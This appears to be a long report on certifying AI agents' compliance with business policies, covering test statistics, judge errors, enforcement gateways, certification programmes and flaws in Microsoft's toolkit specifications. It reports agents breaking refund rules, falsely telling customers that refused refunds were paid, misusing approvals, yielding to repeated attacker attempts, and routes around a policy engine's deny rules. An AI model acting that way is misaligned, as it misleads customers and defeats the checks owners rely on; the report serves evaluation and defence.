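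After 300 clean runs, the laboratory still can't rule out a violation rate of 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the method for calculating these limits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. Kaur also shows that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77 per cent as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails once in 2,000, so a clean record of that length hardly helps to tell the two rates apart.

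The certificate should also state the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. Showing the same at 95 per cent confidence takes 59 runs.

Each violation makes the claim more expensive. To show a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a laboratory needs:

| Violations seen | Runs needed |
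|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The laboratory has to fix the number of runs before it starts. If it adds runs after each violation until the figures look good enough, the confidence level is no longer 95 per cent.

Even a low violation rate makes at least one violation likely over many tasks. An agent that complies 98 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 independent tasks without a violation. A shop with 50 refund requests a day would therefore see at least one violation on about 64 per cent of days.

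### Runs that are not independent

Suppose a laboratory runs each of 30 requests ten times, for a total of 300 runs. If the agent always does the same thing on a given request, the laboratory has only 30 pieces of evidence, and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Real agents vary somewhat from run to run, so the correct figure lies in between.

An agent's earlier decisions can also affect its later ones. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small models as guards that approve or refuse requests. In one group of tasks, the guard had to withhold refunds above a limit unless a manager had approved them. Each session contained ten requests, and the seventh was forbidden. The third request was ordinary in half the sessions. In the rest, it closely resembled the forbidden request, but somebody had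 lifted the restriction, so the guard was right to allow it.

That one correct decision made every model more likely to allow the forbidden request later, although for some the increase was too small to be sure of. EXAONE-4.5-33B broke the rule in 1 of 1,536 ordinary sessions, so its rate should be below about 0.3 per cent if we treat those sessions as independent. After a correct approval, it broke the rule in 81 of 1,536 sessions, or 5.3 per cent. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87 per cent of the effect, which suggests that the guards copied their earlier decision without checking the new item. The instructions did not state the rule, so a shop that states its limit may see fewer mistakes. Still, a laboratory that starts a new conversation for every test would miss this problem, so it should also test long sessions in which the agent has already paid a large, properly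 approved refund.

A violation that takes several steps can be much more likely than the rates of the individual steps suggest if the steps share a cause. Suppose an agent issues itself an approval in 1 per cent of attempts and misuses an approval in 1 per cent. It does both about once in 10,000 attempts if the two are independent, but about once in 100 if the same misleading tool description causes both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this example.

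They also show that a clean test record gives less assurance when the agent loses less progress after a failed attempt. Suppose a forbidden task has four steps, and an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. Under their assumptions, the chance of completing the task stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. An agent keeps progress if, for example, it can save an approval and use it in a later conversation.

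Dependence can also make the risk smaller than the simple formula suggests. If the agent always mishandles 2 per cent of requests and never the others, a customer who repeats one randomly chosen request 50 times has a 2 per cent chance of getting the agent to mishandle it, rather than the 64 per cent the formula gives. Tian and colleagues therefore measured repeated requests directly instead of extrapolating from the average.

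### When an attacker chooses the requests

An agent's violation rate depends on how the test requests are chosen. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) tested four agents on two sets of attack conversations. Without any monitor, the shopping assistant disclosed personal data after a deletion request in 4 per cent of one set and 96 per cent of the other. The medical agent used data without consent in every conversation of one set and in none of the other. A certificate that gave only one of these rates would be misleading.

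An honest customer sends whatever request the situation calls for, but an attacker looks for one that works and then reuses it. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. So 300 clean runs are fair evidence about ordinary customers but little protection against an attacker who can make 300 attempts. The shop can reduce this risk by having its gateway send a customer to staff after a few refusals, and the certificate should state any such limit.

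### Errors by an automated judge

Checking whether the agent promised a refund that the policy forbids requires reading the conversation. A language model can do this cheaply, but it makes mistakes, and the statistics must account for them.

A test with no flagged runs is weaker evidence if the judge misses violations. If the judge catches a share *s* of violations, *n* runs with no flags give an upper bound of about 3/(*s* × *n*) on the violation rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction agents in live use found only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge caught a fifth of individual violations, the upper bound after 300 unflagged runs would be about 5 per cent. If nobody has measured *s*, unflagged runs give no upper bound.

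False alarms cause the opposite problem. Kahani and colleagues compared a model judge with a fixed check of the agents' tool calls. The judge flagged 88 per cent of the violations and 4 per cent of the harmless conversations. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a violation, the judge would flag 88 of those and 396 of the other 9,900, so about four in five flags would be false.

There is a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. If *f* is the false-alarm rate,

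- true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

In the example this gives (4.84 − 4) ÷ (88 − 4), or 1 per cent, which matches the true rate. If the false-alarm rate were actually 3 per cent, the same flags would imply a true rate of 2.2 per cent, so an error of one percentage point in measuring the judge's false-alarm rate can change the answer by more than a factor of two. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the correction to the pass mark instead, so with this judge a limit of 1 per cent on violations would become a limit of 4.84 per cent on flags. This method is also sensitive to errors in measuring the judge.

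It is better to rely on the judge as little as possible. *ScopeBench* (2026) first counts the violations that software can verify and uses the judge only for the remaining runs. People can then read every flagged run, which removes most of the false alarms. They also need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many violations the judge missed.

### Enforcement points tested in 2026

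Kahani and colleagues mainly wanted to test an enforcement point, a monitor called C-Trace. It checks every tool call and reply against the session's history, applying four rules from EU data-protection law on consent, purpose, unnecessary data and deletion. They ran 400 attack conversations with each of the four agents. They told the agents never to refuse a request, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't count as the monitor's successes. They also recorded the model's answers once and replayed them through each defence, so that variation between runs wouldn't affect the comparison.

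When the monitor had exact information about the data in each message, it let no attack through and blocked no harmless conversation. This mostly confirms that the rules were programmed correctly. The more useful tests deliberately added errors to this information, which the monitor gets from a separate program that recognises personal data in ordinary text. When the researchers made that program miss 10 per cent of the data types, up to 12 per cent of the real violations got through, depending on the agent and the type of attack. When they made it report types that weren't there at the same rate, the monitor raised false alarms on up to 16 per cent of harmless conversations.

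A deterministic rule is therefore only as reliable as the information it receives. The shop's gateway reads the refund amount from a labelled field and the approval from a signed record, so the laboratory can expect exact results.

Madatha also tested enforcement in a control layer for coding agents. The tests used 10 altered files, 15 agents that declared tools they weren't allowed to use, and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. The controls caught all 45. Madatha warns that this shows only that hand-written detectors catch the inputs written for them to catch.

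The 3/*n* rule would be misleading here. A laboratory could run the 45 tests a thousand times and report 45,000 passes, but it would learn nothing new about a 46th command. For an enforcement point, the certifier should look at how many different requirements and inputs the tests cover.

Another part of the same system links each changed file to a requirement. It doesn't qualify for a plain pass because it relies on the coding agent to report its own edits. A later check can find an unreported edit but can't prevent it. Although the surrounding software is deterministic, how often the agent reports its edits depends on the agent's behaviour.

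### Whole agents tested on business policies

In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (October 2026), Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested whole agents in simulated companies. They ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks involving support tickets, refunds, patient records and other office work. Every task contained something that could lead the agent astray, such as a false comment by a customer or a change that the system would refuse. Software flagged suspicious runs, and a person read and judged each one.

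Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40 per cent contained a violation. The four best models had rates of 22 to 24 per cent, with 95 per cent intervals of about 15 to 32 per cent, so the test can't rank them. Because the tasks were chosen to cause trouble, these rates don't predict how often an agent would break policy in ordinary use.

Which model had fewer violations depended on the kind of task. On the six refund and order tasks, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. On tasks with confidential fields or planted documents, GPT-6 Astra had 12 violations in 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 had 3. The 18 clean runs are weak evidence for choosing GPT-6 Astra to handle a shop's refunds. They give an upper bound on its violation rate of 15 per cent if all the runs are independent, and 39 per cent if repeated runs of the same task always agree.

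The rate also depended on the grading rules. After seeing their first results, Sadon and colleagues decided how to grade some unclear cases, which raised the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from 17 to 22 per cent. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four best models on violations but correctly completed only 30 of the 122 tasks it answered. A certificate should therefore also state how often the agent completes its tasks correctly.

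The runs with GPT-6 Astra cost about $1 each. At that price, the 30,000 runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $30,000 in model use. A maker of payment software could afford that, but having people read the conversations would cost far more.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) also tested whole agents, using 12 models with downloadable weights and 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could not finish the job without breaking a rule. For example, an agent might have to make a payment that still lacked one of two required signatures. Software detected violations by checking whether a protected item had changed, so judge error played no part. Across 13,968 runs, the violation rate depended heavily on where the agent found the rule and whether the system pressed it to finish.

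| Where the rule was | Ordinary instructions | Pressed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had almost always opened the document before they broke its rule, so failing to find the rule explains few of the violations. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90 per cent. These rates apply to situations of direct conflict, which don't arise on most working days. But a shop that keeps its refund policy in a staff handbook should not rely on a certificate from a test that put the policy in the request. Lee and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenarios, which avoids counting related runs as independent evidence.

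### If the gateway is strict, does the agent's rate matter?

A strict gateway makes it largely unimportant how often the agent tries to exceed the shop's $200 refund limit. Whether the model attempts a forbidden $350 refund once a year or fifty times a day, the gateway would stop every attempt as long as there was no way to bypass it. Shop owners should therefore have the gateway enforce every rule that software can check exactly.

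The gateway in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark let no change take effect, yet the agents still committed violations in 40 per cent of runs. The most common violation was a false claim, typically telling a customer or colleague that a change had gone through after the gateway had refused it. The benchmark's gateway held back these messages too, but a real shop has to let its agent reply to customers. Software can search a reply for a confidential number, but it is much harder to write an exact rule that catches every way of implying that a refund is on its way.

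Many policies also depend on meaning. Suppose the shop adds a second sentence to its policy, *refund only goods that arrived damaged*. A customer asks for $150 for a torn coat and sends a photo that shows only worn cuffs. The gateway allows the refund because the amount is below the limit. Checking whether the coat arrived damaged requires interpreting the photo and the conversation, which can't be done with a fixed rule about the amount.

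In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) make this argument for company policies in general. They add a second model that checks the whole conversation against the policy and sends the agent corrections. On airline tasks, this raised the share that agents completed correctly in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. That is a useful gain, but the checker is also a language model and can vary from run to run. The shop could instead send every damage claim to a person, which would make the agent's rate matter less but would also remove much of the reason for having an agent.

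### A verdict in two parts

A certifier should pass or fail the enforcement point and report the agent's result as a rate, with its interval and the test conditions. For the shop, whose policy now also covers damaged goods, the verdict could look like this (the figures are invented).

| Part tested | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for single refunds above $200 through the two governed tools | Pass | Every required test passed, including forged approvals, malformed requests and engine errors. |
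| Agent, ordinary requests | 1.0% violations (95% interval 0.5% to 2.2%) | 6 violations in 600 runs, each on a different request drawn at random from the shop's records. |
| Agent, difficult customers | 12% violations (95% interval 8.2% to 17.2%) | 24 violations in 200 runs, each on a different conversation written by the laboratory. |

For the agent, a violation means refunding goods that did not arrive damaged, promising a refund that the policy forbids, or telling a customer that a refused refund has been paid. The laboratory should print this definition with the results, along with the model version, its settings and instructions, where the agent finds the policy, and who judged the conversations. It should also describe the difficult customers, such as those who claim an approval that nobody gave, repeat a refused request, or ask for an unapproved refund just after receiving an approved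 one. The rates apply only if the model behaves the same way with customers as it did in the test.

For an agent that handles 1,000 ordinary requests a month, the interval corresponds to between about 5 and 22 violations. If the owner can accept a violation rate of at most 2 per cent, the agent has not yet qualified, because the upper end of the interval is 2.2 per cent. A new test with 12 violations in 1,200 runs would give the same rate but an upper end of 1.7 per cent, so the agent would qualify.

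The certifier should not combine the two groups of customers. The combined rate of 30 violations in 800 runs, or 3.75 per cent, overstates the rate for ordinary customers and greatly understates it for difficult ones. A low violation rate for the agent also cannot make up for a failed gateway.

If the shop uses a language model to decide whether goods arrived damaged, the model's decisions should count toward the agent's rate, even if the maker calls the model an enforcement point. A few hundred correct decisions would not justify a plain pass.

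## Choosing who tests and keeping the certificate current

A verdict on the shop's agent deserves little trust if the laboratory depends on the maker's goodwill, and the product may change a week after it is tested. Anyone who sets up a certification programme for agents has to decide who will run the tests, who will pay for them, and when a change to the product requires new tests.

### Four ways to run a programme

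In NIST's POSIX programme, the vendor chose and paid the accredited laboratory, which sent NIST a certification fee with its report. NIST aimed to issue the certificate within three weeks if the report had no problems. Under NIST's testing policy, a vendor whose product failed had to correct it, and the laboratory then had to rerun the whole suite. A wrongly configured file or a hardware fault also meant a full rerun. Full reruns were sensible because a repair to one function can break another, and they were practical because NIST estimated that the suite took under three hours to install and under two hours to run. The product had to pass as shipped, so NIST would not validate a system that needed a manual patch first.

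The Open Group relies on a contract. A supplier that wants to call its product UNIX can run the consortium's tests itself, and then signs a trademark licence. In the licence, the supplier guarantees that the product conforms and will continue to conform, and promises to fix any nonconformity within a set time. A supplier that breaks the promise can lose the right to use the name. A NIST certificate recorded the result of one examination, whereas this guarantee also covers later updates that no laboratory has tested. However, somebody has to notice the fault in an update and report it.

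Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many computers, has a conformance programme that uses no test laboratories. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body behind Kubernetes, launched it in November 2017. A vendor runs the public test suite on its own product and posts the log in a public repository. The foundation then checks that the log shows a pass for every required test. Foundation members pay no separate fee. Vendors must certify a recent version at least once a year to keep the certification mark. A vendor could forge a log, but any customer can expose the forgery by running the same suite on its own installation.

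FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that encrypt data), has a certification programme much like the POSIX one. NIST and the Canadian government set it up in 1995. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module and pays NIST a fee to review the report. The reviews have created long queues, and in the early 2020s vendors commonly waited more than a year. Version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, came out in August 2023. Its module got a certificate in March 2025, the month the OpenSSL project stopped supporting the 3.1 series. Users could combine the certified module with a newer version of the rest of the library, which reduced the harm.

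| Programme | Who runs the tests | Who pays | Who decides | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST POSIX | Accredited laboratory chosen by the vendor | Vendor | NIST | The vendor repairs the product and the laboratory reruns the whole suite. |
| Open Group UNIX licence | Supplier or a laboratory | Supplier | The Open Group | The supplier repairs the product in a set time, sometimes under a waiver, or can lose the name. |
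| Kubernetes | Vendor | Vendor | CNCF, from a public log | The vendor gets no mark until every required test passes. |
| FIPS 140 | Accredited laboratory chosen by the vendor | Vendor | NIST and the Canadian government | The vendor repairs the module and the laboratory tests it again. |

The maker pays in every row, so none of these programmes removes the conflict of interest this creates. They differ in how easily an outsider can check the result. Few methods would suit a gateway with an exact refund rule better than the Kubernetes one, because the shop can run the public tests on its own installation. That method would not work for the agent's violation rate, which depends on fresh conversations and on the people who judge them.

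NIST's programme lasted less than a decade. It stopped issuing POSIX certificates around the end of 1997, and NIST withdrew FIPS 151-2 in February 2000. The main reason seems to have been a change in federal policy. A 1996 law directed agencies to use standards written by industry bodies where practical, and NIST then gave up many of its own standards for commercial software. Another law that year ended the GSBCA's power to hear disputes over computer contracts, so losing bidders could no longer bring cases like the Coast Guard one there. The Open Group and the IEEE later offered POSIX certification. Buyers of agent certificates should ask who will keep the register if the certifier closes, since they may need to look up a product years after its examination.

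### Laboratories with other interests

The rules permitted Hewlett-Packard, a computer manufacturer, to run one of the first seven POSIX laboratories. The accreditation handbook, *POSIX Portable Operating System Interface* (Horlick and Gray, 1995), allowed a manufacturer's laboratory to test its own company's products. The laboratory needed policies to protect its staff from commercial and financial pressure, and had to be organised so that its judgement stayed independent.

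Accreditation lasted a year. One or two assessors visited a laboratory before its first accreditation and every two years after that, typically for a day and the following morning. They interviewed staff, watched them run the suite, and could bring printed results for the staff to interpret. Such a visit is a good check of competence, but much weaker evidence about whether the laboratory's employer puts pressure on staff, because a policy on independence is easy to write. Horlick and Gray cautioned that accreditation guaranteed neither a laboratory's performance nor its test data.

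NIST's list of September 1991 covered products from seven suppliers and named the laboratory that tested each one. Hewlett-Packard was not among the suppliers, and its laboratory had tested none of the products, so this early list gives no sign that the company certified itself. Mindcraft, a laboratory in Palo Alto, had tested products for five of the seven suppliers. Outside laboratories also have a reason to please vendors, because vendors choose which laboratory to hire next.

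DataFocus, another of the first seven laboratories, had closer ties to the companies in the Coast Guard dispute. By September 1991 it had tested Unisys's CTOS II, an operating system from the same family as the one the Coast Guard was to replace. It later had a contract from Microsoft to enhance NT's POSIX subsystem, and it belonged to the team that bid with Unisys. If DataFocus had also tested NT, it could have had a financial interest in the result. But the GSBCA's finding on NT's conformance document doesn't name Microsoft's laboratory, so it doesn't show that DataFocus tested a product it was paid to improve.

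The same finding, which describes the conformance document as drafted by Microsoft and its laboratory, is firmer evidence of a different problem. A laboratory is less likely to notice a mistake in a document it helped write, even though giving such help is not fraud. The laboratory was supposed to use the conformance document to configure the test suite, and after August 1994 the rules no longer required anyone to audit most of the document.

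The more a laboratory gets to decide, the more dangerous its outside interests are. POSIX laboratories had to run the official suite unedited, and NIST let them alter only five named files in the report. An employee who wanted to favour Hewlett-Packard had few ways to do so short of forgery. The resolved codes left more room for judgement, but NIST reviewed each one.

A laboratory that tests agents has far more discretion. It writes the difficult conversations, decides whether a vague reply counts as a promise of a refund, and picks the people who read the transcripts. A maker's own laboratory could reasonably run the gateway's fixed tests if the suite and the logs are public, but somebody else should measure the agent's violation rate. The certifier could collect the fee from the maker and choose the laboratory, so that a laboratory would not lose its next job for failing a product.

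### Outside assessment in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

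- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems found;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

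The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not saying who may carry out the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is sound, because a company could hire a firm that had designed its controls and still claim to have an external auditor. Desai's remedies deserve careful examination, though, because Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules on qualifications would probably bring such a firm business and keep out some cheaper rivals.

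Desai wants assessors to use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and disclose their commercial relationships before work begins. Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures and perhaps the most useful. A one-line disclosure naming NT's laboratory and its other contracts with Microsoft would have answered the question about DataFocus. Accreditation costs more, and Desai acknowledges that an expensive process could shut out small developers.

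The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

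Because of the order of these deadlines, the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they need, and a company could easily ask its auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be judging its own work, much as Microsoft's laboratory did if it relied on the document it had helped to draft. The companies can avoid this by using one firm for advice and another for the audit.

An audit under the accord would also cover different things from an agent certificate. Even an excellent audit of OpenAI's internal controls would provide no evidence that a shop's gateway enforces a $200 limit, or that the shop's browser can't bypass it.

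In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government considered certifying the professionals who assess AI, certifying assessment methods and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with professionals, partly because the standards needed for the other two were still immature. The plan included a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

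That is a reasonable order for agents too. NIST could accredit POSIX laboratories because it had a detailed standard and an official suite, so an assessor could watch the staff run it. No comparable suite yet exists for testing an agent's compliance with an arbitrary company policy. Professional certification would not solve the problem of payment, however, because a highly qualified assessor can still be too lenient with a client.

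### Which changes need a new test

An agent certifier can copy NIST's 30-day limit on results from a superseded suite, but the agent is likely to change more often than the suite. The shop's agent might get a new model one week and a new tool the next, and staff might rewrite its instructions several times in between.

FIPS 140 scales the new testing to the change. If a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory only has to confirm this. If it affects less than about 30 per cent of the module's security features, the laboratory tests the altered parts and repeats a set of older tests to catch new damage. A larger change needs a full validation. The percentage would be a poor guide for agents, because one added sentence in the instructions can affect every conversation. It is more useful to ask which part of the verdict a change could make untrue. For the shop, the rules could look like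 this:

| Change | Gateway tests | Agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| New gateway version or setting | Full | None, unless the model receives different messages from the gateway |
| New refund limit or other change to the policy | Full | Full |
| New model, or a new version of the same model | None | Full |
| New instructions about refunds | None | Full |
| New instructions on another subject | None | Sample |
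| New tool, tool server or login | Every new channel, and assertions 6 and 7 | Requests that could involve the new tool |
| New ruling on the policy's meaning | Assertions that the ruling affects | Requests that the ruling affects |
| New version of the test suite | New and altered tests, within 30 days | New and altered tests, within 30 days |
| New colours on the shop's dashboard | None | None |

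A new model needs no gateway tests because the refund rule produces the same result whichever model sends the request. The exception is a model with built-in tools, such as its own browser, and the certifier should treat each tool as a new channel. Even a small gateway update triggers a full retest because the tests run automatically and cost almost nothing, as POSIX reruns did.

Agent tests are more expensive. The shop's earlier verdict was based on 600 ordinary requests and 200 difficult conversations. At $1 a run, repeating all 800 would cost $800 in model use, or $41,600 a year if the shop changed its refund instructions every week. Paying people to read the conversations would add to this. The shop could cut model costs to $9,600 a year by releasing its changes together once a month.

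The sample for minor changes has limited power. Suppose the laboratory runs 59 ordinary requests after somebody rewrites the agent's greeting. If the new wording has raised the violation rate to 5 per cent, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one violation. If the rate has risen only from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance is 70 per cent, compared with 45 per cent if the rate had not risen. A single violation would therefore be weak evidence that the rate had risen.

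Small increases can also add up. Ten harmless-looking edits that each add 0.2 percentage points would take the rate from 1 to 3 per cent, and the samples might never reveal the increase. The certificate therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers. A full agent test every three months seems reasonable for a product that handles money. The AICPA and AIUC offering that Desai describes already includes quarterly retesting.

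Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge. The company that hosts a model may update it under the same name, or the operator of a tool server may rewrite a tool's description. The maker's contracts should require fixed versions or advance notice of changes. Software can also compare the versions in use each day with those on the certificate and warn the owner if they differ. It can't detect a change that a supplier makes without a new version number, so the shop should still check its payment records every month.

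### When a certificate delays a security fix

A strict retest rule can make a product less safe. NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, so a federal agency that fixes a flaw in a validated module may fall out of compliance.

OpenSSL's users faced this choice in November 2007, when the project disclosed that its validated module could produce overly predictable random numbers, which can help an attacker guess secret keys. The cause was an error in a self-test that the standard required. The certificate covered only the code that the laboratory had examined, so the project had to submit a corrected version for approval. Until it was approved, users who wanted the fix had to run a module that wasn't validated.

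NIST has since added a shorter route for changes that only repair known vulnerabilities. In January 2025 FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US agencies, issued a policy that lets providers use a patched version of a validated module before its own validation is complete.

An agent certifier should adopt that approach from the start. Suppose researchers discover that the shop's gateway accepts forged approvals, and the maker releases a fix the same day. If thieves take an average of $500 a day through the flaw, waiting 60 days for a retest would cost the shop $30,000. The untested fix might contain its own fault, but if the chance of an equally costly one is 5 per cent, the expected loss over the same period is $1,500. The shop should install the fix at once, and could have a person approve every refund until the retest to reduce the remaining risk.

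The certificate can stay in force during this time with the note "patched on 4 December, retest due by 18 December". In return, the maker should run the full gateway suite before releasing the fix and publish the log, as Kubernetes vendors do. The laboratory then repeats the tests. If the patched gateway fails, the certifier suspends the certificate until the maker repairs the gateway.

Makers could abuse this route by labelling an ordinary update as a security fix. The certifier can require the maker to name the flaw being fixed and change nothing else, and the laboratory can compare the code before and after the fix. A maker that includes other changes should lose access to the faster route.

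If the old version's certificate stays valid, a cautious shop owner may keep the vulnerable gateway because of its clean record. The certifier should therefore also mark that certificate as unsafe on the day the fix comes out and withdraw it a week later, so that the shop must install the fix to stay certified.

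## Judging the agent certificates on offer in 2026

In 2026, suppliers of AI agents may claim conformance with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit or hold a certificate called AIUC-1. Claims of conformance with the toolkit rest on software tests that adopters run themselves, mostly on the enforcement point and its log. AIUC-1 combines attack tests on a whole agent with an audit of the supplier's procedures. A buyer can ask the same questions about both: who tested what, against which text, how much the tests covered, what happened to failures, what stops a maker from designing a product just to pass the tests, and when the claim lapses.

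### Microsoft's three levels

As of June 2026, Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* defines three levels. Baseline covers the policy engine and the audit log. Standard adds cryptographic identities for agents, limits on the authority one agent can pass to another, and control of Model Context Protocol tools. Advanced adds isolation of running agents and signing keys stored in secure hardware, for cases where a regulator or business partner can't trust the operator.

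A product must pass every test for its level, and each level names its requirements. This is a better design than the 80 per cent threshold for Model Context Protocol libraries. Six requirements apply at every level:

| No. | Requirement |
|---|---|
| B-1 | The product intercepts every tool call before it runs, and has no bypass paths. |
| B-2 | The same input and the same policy always give the same decision. |
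| B-3 | The engine returns only ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP or DEFER. |
| B-4 | Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an outsider can detect later changes. |
| B-5 | An error during policy evaluation results in DENY and a log entry. |
| B-6 | A lower-level policy can't loosen a DENY rule set above it. |

A refund gateway should meet nearly all of these. B-1 is the weak point because it covers only tool calls, and an agent can also act without making one. In the guardscope experiment, the toolkit's gateway and a second permission system checked every tool call but missed every other action. A maker could argue that this setup satisfies B-1. The guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* says that the toolkit enforces policy in Python middleware, not in the operating system's kernel, and that Microsoft recommends running agents in separate containers.

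### Requirements that contradict the specification

Each requirement cites a section of a formal specification. Baseline relies on two, both drafts from Microsoft. The main one is *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), dated 16 May 2026, and the other is the *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*.

For B-1, the cited section defines the data in a tool request and the order of four checks, but has no rule on bypass paths. For B-3, the cited section lists different decisions altogether. Microsoft's own code and its newer policy layer add two more sets:

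| Text or code | Possible decisions |
|---|---|
| Requirement B-3 | allow, deny, modify, step up, defer |
| Draft policy engine specification | allow, deny, audit, block |
| Rust library | allow, deny, requires approval, rate limit |
| Agent Control Specification | allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |

The draft requires an engine to support all four of its actions, but B-3 forbids any value outside its own five, so no engine can follow both. The decisions for the Rust library come from a comment in Microsoft's *policy.rs*. Microsoft lists that library at Baseline, although one of its decisions, "rate limit", is not among B-3's values.

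The mismatch affects the refund policy because the draft has no equivalent of STEP_UP and DEFER, the decisions that send an action to a person. The draft does have a setting that requires human approval, but when it is on, the standard interceptor denies every tool call. A shop that wanted a person to review refunds above $200 could not arrange that with the interceptor alone.

B-5 has a conflict over how to handle errors. Under the draft's fail-closed rule, the engine denies an action after any error, including an error in communicating with an outside policy engine such as Cedar. Under its fallback rule, the engine skips an outside engine that reports an error, tries the next one and, if they all fail, applies the policy's default action, which is "allow" unless the policy's author changes it. If the shop kept its refund limit in Cedar and Cedar failed, the fail-closed rule would block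 an unapproved $350 refund, but the fallback rule would allow it by default.

A branch office can get around B-6 by choosing a new name for its rule. Suppose head office denies refunds above $200 in a rule called "refund-limit" with priority 200. If the branch writes an "allow" rule with the same name, the engine must discard it. But the branch can add a rule called "branch-refunds", with priority 300, that allows the refund tool. The engine sorts the rules by priority and stops at the first match, so it allows a $350 refund without reaching head office's rule. The branch can also switch off inheritance, which removes every policy above its own. Elsewhere, the draft states that a denial from any source blocks the action. The draft's worked example covers only the rule with the same name, so a test based on it would miss both routes.

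Conformance requires some unsafe behaviour. If a rule refers to a field that doesn't exist, the engine must treat the condition as false, so a refund limit with a misnamed field never applies and the default allows the refund. Setting the default to "deny" and permitting only refunds up to $200 would fix this. But when no policy is loaded, a conforming engine must allow the action, so an engine that refused every action until somebody loaded a policy would fail to conform.

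The draft also lets each library handle comparisons between numbers and text differently. If a tool sends the amount as the text "350", two conforming libraries may give different verdicts on the same refund.

Microsoft deserves credit for publishing the drafts, which lets outsiders find these faults before they cause losses. But until Microsoft resolves them, a tester can't know which behaviour to count as a pass. The text is also about to change. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes ACS as the policy layer for version 5.0 of the toolkit, so a buyer should ask which policy layer a supplier tested.

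### Whose code the suite tests

Microsoft instructs adopters to install its own packages and then run nine Python test files stored beside them. The instructions include no step for connecting the tests to anyone else's product, so an adopter who follows them literally appears to be testing Microsoft's code. Yet Microsoft says a failed test will identify the requirement "your implementation violates".

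That is still useful if the adopter's agent uses the toolkit unchanged, because the results cover one component of the agent. They don't cover the adopter's connection to that component, where a framework might ignore the engine's verdict or a second tool server might bypass the engine. A company that wrote its own engine would have to adapt the tests before using them, and a buyer would then need to see what the company had changed.

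Microsoft describes the suite as one file per specification, but one of the ten specifications cited in the requirements, the AgentMesh Wire Protocol, has no file of its own. Requirement S-5, at the Standard level, uses this protocol to ensure that agents sign every message and detect replayed ones. Without replay detection, somebody could copy a genuine approval message and send it again. Another file may test S-5, so a buyer who depends on S-5 should ask for the name of the test.

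The evidence for Microsoft's own libraries was also incomplete in June 2026. By Microsoft's summary, the Standard level covers six specifications.

| Library | Level listed | Tests listed | Specifications at that level with no test listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Advanced | All nine files | Wire protocol |
| TypeScript | Standard | Policy engine, identity, MCP gateway | Audit, wire protocol, framework adapter |
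| .NET | Standard | Policy engine, identity | Audit, MCP gateway, wire protocol, framework adapter |
| Rust | Baseline | Policy engine, audit | None |
| Go | Baseline | Policy engine, audit | None |

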